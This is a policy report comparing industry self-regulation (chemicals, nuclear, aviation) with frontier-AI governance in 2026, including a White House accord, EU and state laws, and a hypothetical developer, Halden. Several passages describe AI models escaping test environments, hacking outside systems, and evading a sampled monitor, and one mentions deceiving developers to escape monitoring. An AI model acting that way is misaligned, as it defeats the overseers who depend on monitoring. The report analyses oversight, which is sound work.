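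Later research on pollution points in the same direction. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using a method meant to separate the effect of joining from differences in the kind of company that joins. They found that member companies' plants produced about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, looked at accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and their work generally supports the programme. Members may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions.

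From 2005, Responsible Care required members to obtain certification from an outside body. King thinks his research with Lenox contributed to the programme's reform. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says effective schemes often use impartial outsiders to check compliance and rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. However, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no statistically significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

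### When it pays to keep a promise

A simple inequality helps to explain why INPO seems to have worked better than Responsible Care. Let *G* be what a company gains by breaking a promise, *F* what it loses if others catch and punish it, and *p* the probability that they do. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise if

*pF* > *G*.

Suppose Halden has promised six weeks of safety tests before each release. Skipping them would gain it $10 million in early sales, and getting caught would cost it $30 million in fines, lost customers and higher insurance premiums. If the chance of getting caught is 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 30 = $6 million, so Halden breaks the promise and gains $4 million on average. At a chance of 0.5, the expected penalty is $15 million, so cheating would lose $5 million on average and Halden runs the tests. Cheating breaks even when the chance of getting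 caught is one in three. If that chance can't rise above 0.2, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable.

INPO's inspections raise *p*, and its grades, the insurer's premiums and the NRC's power to close a plant raise *F*. The gain from cheating was also smaller in nuclear power because, as King and Lenox note, government regulation reduced competition between utilities. Under the original Responsible Care programme, companies graded themselves and the association expelled nobody, so both *p* and *F* were low.

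The inequality also suggests why certification may have changed so little. If a company stood to gain $10 million by breaking the chemical code and the penalty would cost it only $5 million, even certain detection would not have deterred it. Another possible reason is that the codes prescribed management practices instead of emission levels, so a plant could satisfy its certifier and still pollute heavily.

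The inequality simplifies how real companies behave, since some managers keep promises because they believe in them and others misjudge their chances of getting caught. It also works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If an accident at Halden could cause $500 billion of damage and Halden is worth $50 billion, no penalty will make it bear the full cost. For such dangers it is better to catch broken promises before anyone gets hurt, which requires inspections.

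King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate members and punish them. Two examples from the oil spill commission support this view. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which its chairman ended in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Power companies, which had opposed regulation of coal ash, followed their own voluntary plan for storing it until a dam in Tennessee gave way in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons. The commission concluded that industry self-policing can supplement public regulation but cannot replace it.

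### Aviation's voluntary reporting programmes

US airlines and regulators face a different problem, getting people to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed. If a pilot briefly flies at the wrong altitude without incident, regulators may never find out unless the pilot tells them. A pilot who expects punishment probably won't, and the next crew may make the same mistake when another plane is in the way.

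The Aviation Safety Reporting System addresses this by keeping reports confidential. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA is easier to trust with these reports because it doesn't punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them promptly. Many airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights to find risky patterns, such as planes approaching a runway too fast.

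In terms of the inequality, these programmes accept a smaller penalty in order to learn about more mistakes. This makes sense for honest errors, because a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude by mistake gains nothing from it. It would work badly for an airline that skipped repairs to save money, since the airline could confess and keep the savings. Aviation therefore combines voluntary reports with mandatory ones, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out, and regulators keep the power to punish deliberate violations.

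Major US airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold, so the accident rate per flight fell by more than 95 percent. Confidential reporting can explain only part of this, because much of the improvement came before it began in 1976, and aircraft, navigation and regulation improved too. Manufacturers also had a strong commercial motive to make flying safer, since only 20 percent of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s.

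In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that groups of companies were key to improving safety in both industries, and that groups such as the Frontier Model Forum could similarly use AI developers' expertise and resources without burdening them too much. They qualify the lessons for frontier AI and address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, so they are not proposing to rely on industry groups alone.

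Confidential reporting is probably the easiest part of aviation's system to copy. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) suggests one database where AI workers could raise concerns and another for users and others affected by the technology. *Beyond Training* endorses a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate reporting AI incidents from liability for them and to have independent authorities investigate. An engineer at Halden who finds a faulty test could then report it without exposing the company to a lawsuit based on the report.

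Other features of aviation are harder to transfer to AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that AI capabilities change quickly, so an audit before release has to assess something that keeps changing, and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about an airworthiness standard. A report of an engine failure in one Boeing 737 is useful to every airline that flies the same aircraft, but a report about Halden's AI model may be out of date within months and may not apply to Tarn's at all.

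### A model of voluntary commitments in an AI race

Companies might join a scheme with real penalties if they were free to stay out. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) explores this with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy those who do well.

In their model, two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. A careful developer pays a cost *c* in each round and moves at speed 1. A risky one pays nothing and moves at a faster speed *s*. In each round, the two share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. If both are careful, each gets *b*/2 − *c*. If only one is careful, it gets *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* and its competitor gets *sb*/(*s* + 1). The first to finish also wins a large prize *B*, which they share if they tie. But a developer that took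 risks has a probability *r* of a disaster in which it loses everything.

Han and colleagues mostly use *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 steps. If the chance of disaster is 0.6, these values give the following average gains per round, with Halden's listed first.

| | Tarn is careful | Tarn takes risks |
|---|---|---|
| Halden is careful | 51, 51 | 0.6, 61 |
| Halden takes risks | 61, 0.6 | 30.8, 30.8 |

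For example, when both developers are careful, each gets 1 per round from the market and 50 from its half of the prize, for a total of 51. A risky developer facing a careful one finishes in about 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it. It also gets 2.4 from the market, but it has a 40 percent chance of keeping the total, so its expected payoff is about 61 per round. As in the earlier testing example, each developer's own interest conflicts with their joint interest.

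This conflict exists only at intermediate levels of risk. With *s* = 1.5, the developers are collectively better off taking risks if the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*, or one in three. Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78 percent, they learn to be careful without help. A regulator that punished all risk-taking would therefore prevent some that is beneficial in the model, and regulators often can't know the risk in advance.

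Han and colleagues let developers promise to be careful before the race. The promise binds only if both make it, and only someone who breaks it can face punishment. Punishment slows the cheat's development, and a developer that punishes its competitor also slows itself down. Developers can follow one of five strategies:

- make the promise, keep it if the other side also promises, and punish cheats
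- do the same but leave the punishing to others
- make the promise and break it
- openly refuse to promise and take risks
- refuse to promise but be careful anyway

Developers using either of the first two strategies take risks if the other developer refuses to promise. In a population of 100, developers meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, but they occasionally experiment at random.

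When the risk is low, most developers end up refusing the promise and taking risks openly. In the lower part of the intermediate range, developers who keep their promises and punish cheats become the most common. At higher levels of risk, most developers are careful without a promise. The results are similar if an outside institution, such as the European Union, punishes the cheats. Voluntary promises with penalties thus produce more safety than punishment alone where developers need it, without suppressing risk-taking where it benefits both developers. If punishment is weak, however, cheats survive.

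At intermediate risk, a developer does worse by refusing to promise. Its competitor then takes risks too, and each gets a payoff of 30.8, rather than the 61 a developer gets by exploiting a careful competitor. Two developers that promise and keep their word each get 51, minus a small deduction for making the commitment. The competitor clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks contain the same kind of threat, but no penalty for companies that break their own rules.

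The model's assumptions are quite favourable to voluntary commitments. It assumes that developers can always tell when a competitor has cheated, so *p* in the earlier inequality is 1. It also assumes that the commitments are enforceable, which Han and colleagues think ordinary contracts could achieve, although competition law might forbid some of them. The basic analysis covers races between two developers, though Han and colleagues expect similar results with more.

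The most important assumption is that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. The model's "social welfare" is the developers' combined gain and leaves out everyone else, which is why racing can count as socially desirable even with a one-in-four chance of disaster. If a disaster could also poison a city's water supply, careful development would be better for society than racing at much lower levels of risk, and letting developers refuse the promise would be dangerous. The model therefore gives some support to voluntary promises with compulsory penalties, but little to exempting companies whose accidents would harm others.

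### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI has few companies, as nuclear power did when 26 chief executives could meet in one room. But while INPO could include every American nuclear utility, an American AI forum can't easily include developers in China or people who modify open-weight models. AI developers also compete much harder than utilities did, so they gain more by breaking a promise.

Competition would also make INPO's methods difficult to copy. If Tarn lent engineers to inspect Halden, those engineers could bring Halden's training methods back to Tarn. The regulator for offshore drilling raised a similar worry about the oil industry, where companies keep more of their technology secret than nuclear utilities do. Independent auditors who work for no competitor would reduce this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside assessments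 of leading developers' safety and security practices. The auditors would still need access to confidential material, and developers would have to pay them enough to attract people who understand frontier models. INPO attracts qualified staff by matching industry salaries.

AI companies share a reputation to some extent. A disaster with one company's model could lead governments to restrict all of them, which gives careful developers a reason to watch careless ones. However, AI companies also advertise themselves as safer than their competitors, and customers can switch easily, so Halden might gain from a moderately bad accident at Tarn. The nuclear industry founded INPO after its defining accident, and the public's reaction to that accident kept the industry from expanding in the United States for more than 30 years. AI developers have had embarrassing incidents but nothing with comparable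 consequences for the whole industry.

AI accidents are also harder to detect. When a reactor shuts down automatically, the operator knows immediately and can count it. If someone uses a chatbot to help plan a cyberattack, the developer may never learn that its model contributed, and a stolen copy of a model can run unmonitored. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in an issue brief that AI developers are still in the early stages of building ways to share information and report incidents, and it looks to aviation and nuclear power for guidance. Until developers agree on what counts as a near miss, a drop in reports could mean either that models are safer or that developers are reporting fewer of their incidents.

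No insurer has as much influence over frontier AI developers as the nuclear mutual has over utilities, partly because of who suffers the loss. A utility needs insurance for its own multibillion-dollar plant, which an accident could destroy, so the insurer has an interest in preventing one. If someone misuses Halden's model, Halden's servers keep working and most of the damage falls on others. An insurer would care about that damage only if courts or a law made Halden pay for it. Even then, the insurer would have little accident data for setting premiums and would need some equivalent of INPO's grades to tell good developers from bad ones.

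The largest difference is the regulator's power. An American utility can't run a reactor without a licence from the NRC, and INPO tells the agency when it finds serious problems at a plant. An AI developer can generally release a model in the United States without a licence. Han and colleagues contrast this with vaccines, whose makers can't collect their prize until an authority has approved the product. The US government forced a model offline with its June 2026 export order, but the order was an improvised letter on doubtful legal grounds. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could complain to officials if they found that another member was ignoring its own safety framework, but no federal agency has the NRC's combination of resident inspectors, technical standards and clear authority to shut the operation down.

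## The White House accord of September 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration made two voluntary arrangements with frontier developers rather than trying to create an AI regulator like the NRC. In June it invited them to submit powerful models for a confidential government review, and in September six companies signed an accord promising to check themselves.

### The June order

Trump created the review in an executive order on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He had been ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May, with leading AI executives invited to watch, but abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

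In the review, officials use classified tests to measure how well models can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count. If the model will count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

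Suppose Halden, the invented developer, wants to give a group of banks early access to its model on 31 March. It could give the model to the government on 1 March. If the testers find that the model can break into a power company's network, Halden may add safeguards or delay the release, but the framework requires neither. The order expressly does not authorise a licence or approval requirement for new models. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that such voluntary rules are quick to write and involve companies in the drafting, but that only reputation and public scrutiny push companies to follow them.

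The voluntary framework leaves the government's other powers intact. The clause about licensing limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence before foreigners could use Anthropic's newest models. A developer deciding whether to cooperate with a voluntary review therefore has to consider what else the government could do to it.

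### The secret framework

The officials had 60 days to design the review. On 4 August Axios reported that the White House would not publish the result. Within a week, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute objected in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) that the public would not learn which companies were covered or invited, what criteria the testers used, or who the trusted partners were.

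Londoño mainly argues that this secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. A developer already says its model is safe, and an outside evaluator is useful because it can tell everyone else whether to believe that. If nobody knows who the evaluators are or what they looked for, a favourable result does little to support the developer's claim. People may suspect that a company passed because it has friends in the administration, or that another failed because it doesn't. Londoño also asks whether a developer whose false safety claim got past the government's reviewers could still be liable for the damage.

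In a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories, which include the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, rarely agree on regulation. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but pointed out that the government would gain the power to restrict the public's access to a model. They also wanted Congress to see how the process worked before writing its own rules, and feared that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and lead to regulatory capture.

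The government has good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train its model to pass them and a hostile state could learn which attacks worry the NSA. The case for hiding the definition of a covered model is much weaker, though a precise threshold might reveal something about what the agency can do. A small developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will need a month of review, while larger competitors already in the process can plan for it.

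### Four layers of checks

Trump and leaders of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September. It followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The text takes up a single page, apart from the signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

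1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers want, both in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
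4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer contains the only safety rules, and each company writes its own. The internal team and the external auditor then check whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. If Halden intends its controls to catch only the crudest attempts to make a nerve agent, and they do, an auditor could truthfully pass Halden even though subtler attempts succeed.

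The companies also promised to meet regularly to update their safety standards. These meetings could make the first layer more uniform and more demanding. But the six companies are rivals, and the White House's endorsement does not exempt them from antitrust law.

The accord's only sentence on legislation reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories added that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required it. Trump was less open to a law. On the same day, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the technology's progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball.

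Trump defended self-policing partly on grounds of expertise. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said. But his June order had told the NSA to develop tests for such models. The government may not have enough experts to examine every safety control at six companies. That would be a reason to let private auditors do most of the examinations, but it is a poor reason for the government not to see their results.

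### Who wrote the accord and who signed it

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the accord and circulated the draft. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea arose when he sat next to Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. He then discussed it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who helped gather support. Huang and administration officials reportedly also helped shape the text before the executives arrived for lunch at the White House.

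Zuckerberg and Huang signed, as did Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read Sacks's remark as a declaration that the job was done.

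Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord, although both had signed the 2023 pledges. The missing signatures matter less for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which the accord covers even when customers use them through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. But the accord doesn't cover models that Microsoft and Amazon develop themselves, developers in China and Europe, or people who modify open-weight models.

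Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had committed to them before. Anthropic, for example, had already given METR access to unpublished evidence for part of a risk report. The accord's main addition is that six companies now promise the same structure. They include Nvidia, best known for chips, and xAI, which Thomas had singled out as the one major developer outside the Frontier Model Forum.

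### Who oversees it

At the signing, Trump said that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". A White House task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The administration calls the task force the Super Intelligence Force, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

One of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the memo that justified designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company is still fighting in court. If Anthropic's auditor finds a serious flaw in Claude, the company would have a strong reason not to volunteer that to Michael. Pilots, by contrast, can admit their mistakes to NASA, which has no dispute with them. An accord that relies on companies to disclose problems needs either a recipient they can trust or a legal duty to report.

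Members of Congress have also started to press the task force. In November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged Clayton to speed up AI tools for cyber defence and set strong security standards for autonomous agents. According to LaCasse, they complained that the country had the expertise but lacked a coordinated national strategy.

### The December deadlines

The original accord contained no dates. On 3 December the six companies and the task force agreed on some, and the White House published them that evening. The table shows those dates, as Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and points that the accord and the new commitments leave open.

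| Layer | What the companies promised, and by when | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | A roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| Internal team | In place by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop a release |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who approves the auditor, what it may see, when it must finish and what it publishes |
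| Board committee | The companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Who counts as independent, and whether the committee must tell anyone outside the company |

Officials had not yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

The dates are also in an odd order, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. A good auditor could use that month to point out weak standards before the company adopts them. But a company could also sign a narrow contract in December and write standards in January that fit it. An auditor hired to inspect only cybersecurity, for example, would have no reason to examine a weak rule on biological weapons.

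LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), more accurately calls the agreement a "nonbinding accord". Trump has called it "morally binding", which gives a regulator nothing to enforce.

A company that broke its promise could still face legal action under other laws. The FTC can sometimes treat a false public claim as deception, although Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. People harmed by a model can also sue. A class action over the Hugging Face incident accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer-access law, and Anthropic warned investors before its share listing about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". These risks existed before the accord,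 but it could increase them slightly, because a company that ignored its own auditor would have written evidence against it in its files.

### A failed audit at Halden

Suppose Halden signs the accord and meets every deadline. Its monitoring system is supposed to raise an alarm when a model under test tries to enter an outside computer. To save money, Halden's engineers have set it to check only one test session in ten. A model then breaks into a supplier's server during a session the system doesn't check.

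The problem may not get past the first layer, because no alarm sounds. Halden chose to check only a tenth of the sessions, so the monitoring has worked as intended.

Suppose the internal team nevertheless finds the break-in a few weeks later in old logs. It asks for every session to be checked before the model goes on sale. An executive agrees to the check, but only after the launch, so that Halden doesn't lose its place to its competitor, Tarn. The team works for Halden and has nobody outside the company to tell. Executives do overrule such warnings. On the day of the signing, as Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

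The external auditor then tests the monitoring. It stages 40 break-ins, each in a separate session, and the system catches only 4, as expected when it checks one session in ten. The auditor concludes that the controls don't work because it judges the monitoring by its purpose. It could instead have passed the system for working the way Halden set it. The auditor sends its report to Halden, which hired it under a confidentiality agreement. Halden can dispute the method, ask for a second test under easier conditions or choose a different auditor next year. The accord doesn't oblige the auditor to warn the task force, the supplier whose server the model entered or anyone else.

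Halden's board committee reads the report and orders a repair within six months. It lets the company sell the model in the meantime, because a delay would cost $200 million in revenue. The committee has arguably done what the accord requires, since it received the reports and made sure the company would fix the fault. Halden then truthfully announces that it has completed an independent audit. A hospital reads the announcement and buys the model without learning that it failed.

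Halden's management has behaved badly in this story but may never have broken the accord. Independently of the accord, an employee could leak the report, a court could order Halden to hand it over, or a disclosure law could require the company to reveal the break-in.

The layers still improve the chance that Halden will find a fault. If the controls, the internal team and the auditor each independently missed 30 percent of faults, only 2.7 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would get past all three. In practice more would, because all three work from standards that Halden wrote and would tend to miss whatever those standards overlook. But extra layers do little to protect the hospital if the same executives and directors can decide not to fix the faults they find.

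American law deals with a similar problem in company accounts by requiring listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion with their financial statements. Investors don't see the auditor's working papers, but they do see whether the auditor refused to approve the accounts. AI companies could likewise publish a short verdict and leave out technical details that would help an attacker. INPO's officials would object that publicity makes people less candid with inspectors. A company could answer that objection by reporting failures privately to a public authority, as INPO does with serious problems at nuclear plants, provided the authority could act on them.

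### Whether self-policing is enough

In October, Londoño wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) that the accord points toward a standard for self-regulation and is in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. This is consistent with his complaint in August, when he objected to government secrecy, not outside testing. Companies can also adopt the four layers immediately, while a new law could take Congress years.

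But Londoño's argument against the secret government review also applies to the accord. He wanted an evaluator that would tell the public whether a developer's safety claims were sound, and an auditor that reports only to its client doesn't do that. The accord will meet his test much better than the June framework does if the six companies publish their auditors' conclusions. Otherwise, he has the same reason to distrust the accord as he does the framework.

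Shortly before the accord, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that self-regulation would not be enough and stressed the need to make sure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. The Halden example shows why this takes more than better testing. Halden's board knew about the fault, so more information would not have changed its decision. To decide differently, it would have needed a reason to give the hospital's safety more weight than $200 million in sales.

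Londoño and Wheeler could both be right about the accord, because it can improve on what companies did before and still fall short of what the public needs. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) combines the two views, arguing that the accord can work, but only with binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further and told reporters that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

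The most direct alternative is a mandatory review before release. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes barring developers from releasing frontier models that fail a test for catastrophic risks. Either the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or independent verification organisations would run the tests. Developers can already submit models to CAISI voluntarily, but Third Way considers CAISI's $15 million budget far too small. Anthropic was earning that much roughly every 26 hours in September 2025.

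In the Halden example, such a review could have kept the model off the market until Halden fixed its monitoring, if the reviewers had examined the monitoring as well as the model. It would also have let officials delay products for bad reasons, a serious concern after the June order against Anthropic. Public criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger. In autumn 2026 opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory. Several rival plans for a federal body are still being discussed, but for now a developer can release a model in the United States even if its own auditor has failed it.

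### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two other agreements followed within about ten weeks. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments did not sign.

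The Paris Call's promise to share alerts addresses a weakness in the White House accord. If Halden had signed the Call and treated the break-in as a serious incident, other signatories should have heard about it. But the Call sets no common limits on risk and no deadlines, so the accord is now firmer on auditing. Under the Call, Halden could decide that an outside test was not appropriate and still claim to have kept its commitments.

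The Dumfries House Principles of December are broader still. They grew out of an October meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, to which King Charles III had invited AI companies and others. The signatories promise AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design and stays under human control. They also promise fairness, prudence, respect for human dignity and protection of the environment. It is unclear whether the principles bind the companies in any way. An auditor would also find it harder to judge whether Halden had been prudent than to check whether it had a board committee by 31 January.

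Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House accord, the Dumfries principles and the Paris Call. Microsoft signed all but the accord, and Google signed all but the Paris Call. Companies can choose which promises to make, so a careless developer can avoid making any.

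## Binding rules in California, New York and the European Union

Unlike a voluntary accord, a law binds the developers it covers whether or not they agree to it. California and the European Union now have laws in force for frontier developers, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three leave companies to design most of their own tests and safeguards. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California's law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability the state can enforce.

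### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. Only these larger developers face the law's fines, so a smaller developer could conceal an incident without risking a fine under the law.

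New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that the June version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (legal briefing, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final text copies most of California's definitions and omits the ban (New York State Senate).

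The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, basic duties such as technical documentation and a copyright policy apply to models trained with at least 10²³ calculations. Stricter duties apply from 10²⁵, or when the European Commission's AI Office designates a smaller model as a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

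These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but enforcement of the model rules began on time. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

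| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Strictest duties cover | Developers with models above 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | The same | Models from 10²⁵ calculations, and smaller ones that the AI Office designates |
| What developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | A summary of the training content |
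| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

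New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but both states use the same narrow definition of an incident. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or gets hurt as a result. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It also counts as an incident if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

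In the earlier example of the stolen model and the hospital's records, Halden would probably not have to report the theft in California or New York if no patient was physically harmed. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

### A promise to test before release

Breaking the 2023 White House pledge to test models before release carried no legal penalty of its own. Suppose Halden later promised in its safety framework to spend six weeks checking whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 requires Halden to publish that framework and follow it. When Halden releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

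If Halden is losing customers to its competitor, Tarn, and releases a model after two weeks of tests instead of six, it has departed from its own framework, and California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If Halden also announces that it completed all six weeks, that misleading statement about its compliance is a separate violation. From January, New York's attorney general could bring a similar case.

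Halden could lawfully avoid this by changing its framework. Both states allow a company to do so at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Halden could therefore cut the tests to two weeks, release the model and only then publish the change. Its lawyers might also advise it to promise less from the start, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing". New York makes such vague promises a little harder by requiring frameworks to describe the company's methods "in detail".

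In the EU, Halden would have to evaluate the model even if its framework didn't include tests. The main difference between the systems is that the EU sets some duties of its own, while the American laws mostly hold a company to what it has chosen to promise.

The fines differ just as much. In the earlier example, Halden stood to gain $10 million by skipping its tests. Two violations in California would cost it at most $2 million, so the fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to get caught. The EU could fine Halden up to $60 million if it had $2 billion in annual sales and skipping the tests also broke the Act. Cheating would then be unprofitable if the chance of paying the maximum fine were more than one in six.

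### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act describes its duties for the most powerful models in broad terms. The details are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on reducing technical risks. The Commission published the code in July 2025 and approved it the next month.

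The drafters argued most about outside testing. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while the industry complained that making it compulsory went beyond the Act. The final code requires outside testing, but a developer can skip it if the new model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer can't find suitable experts.

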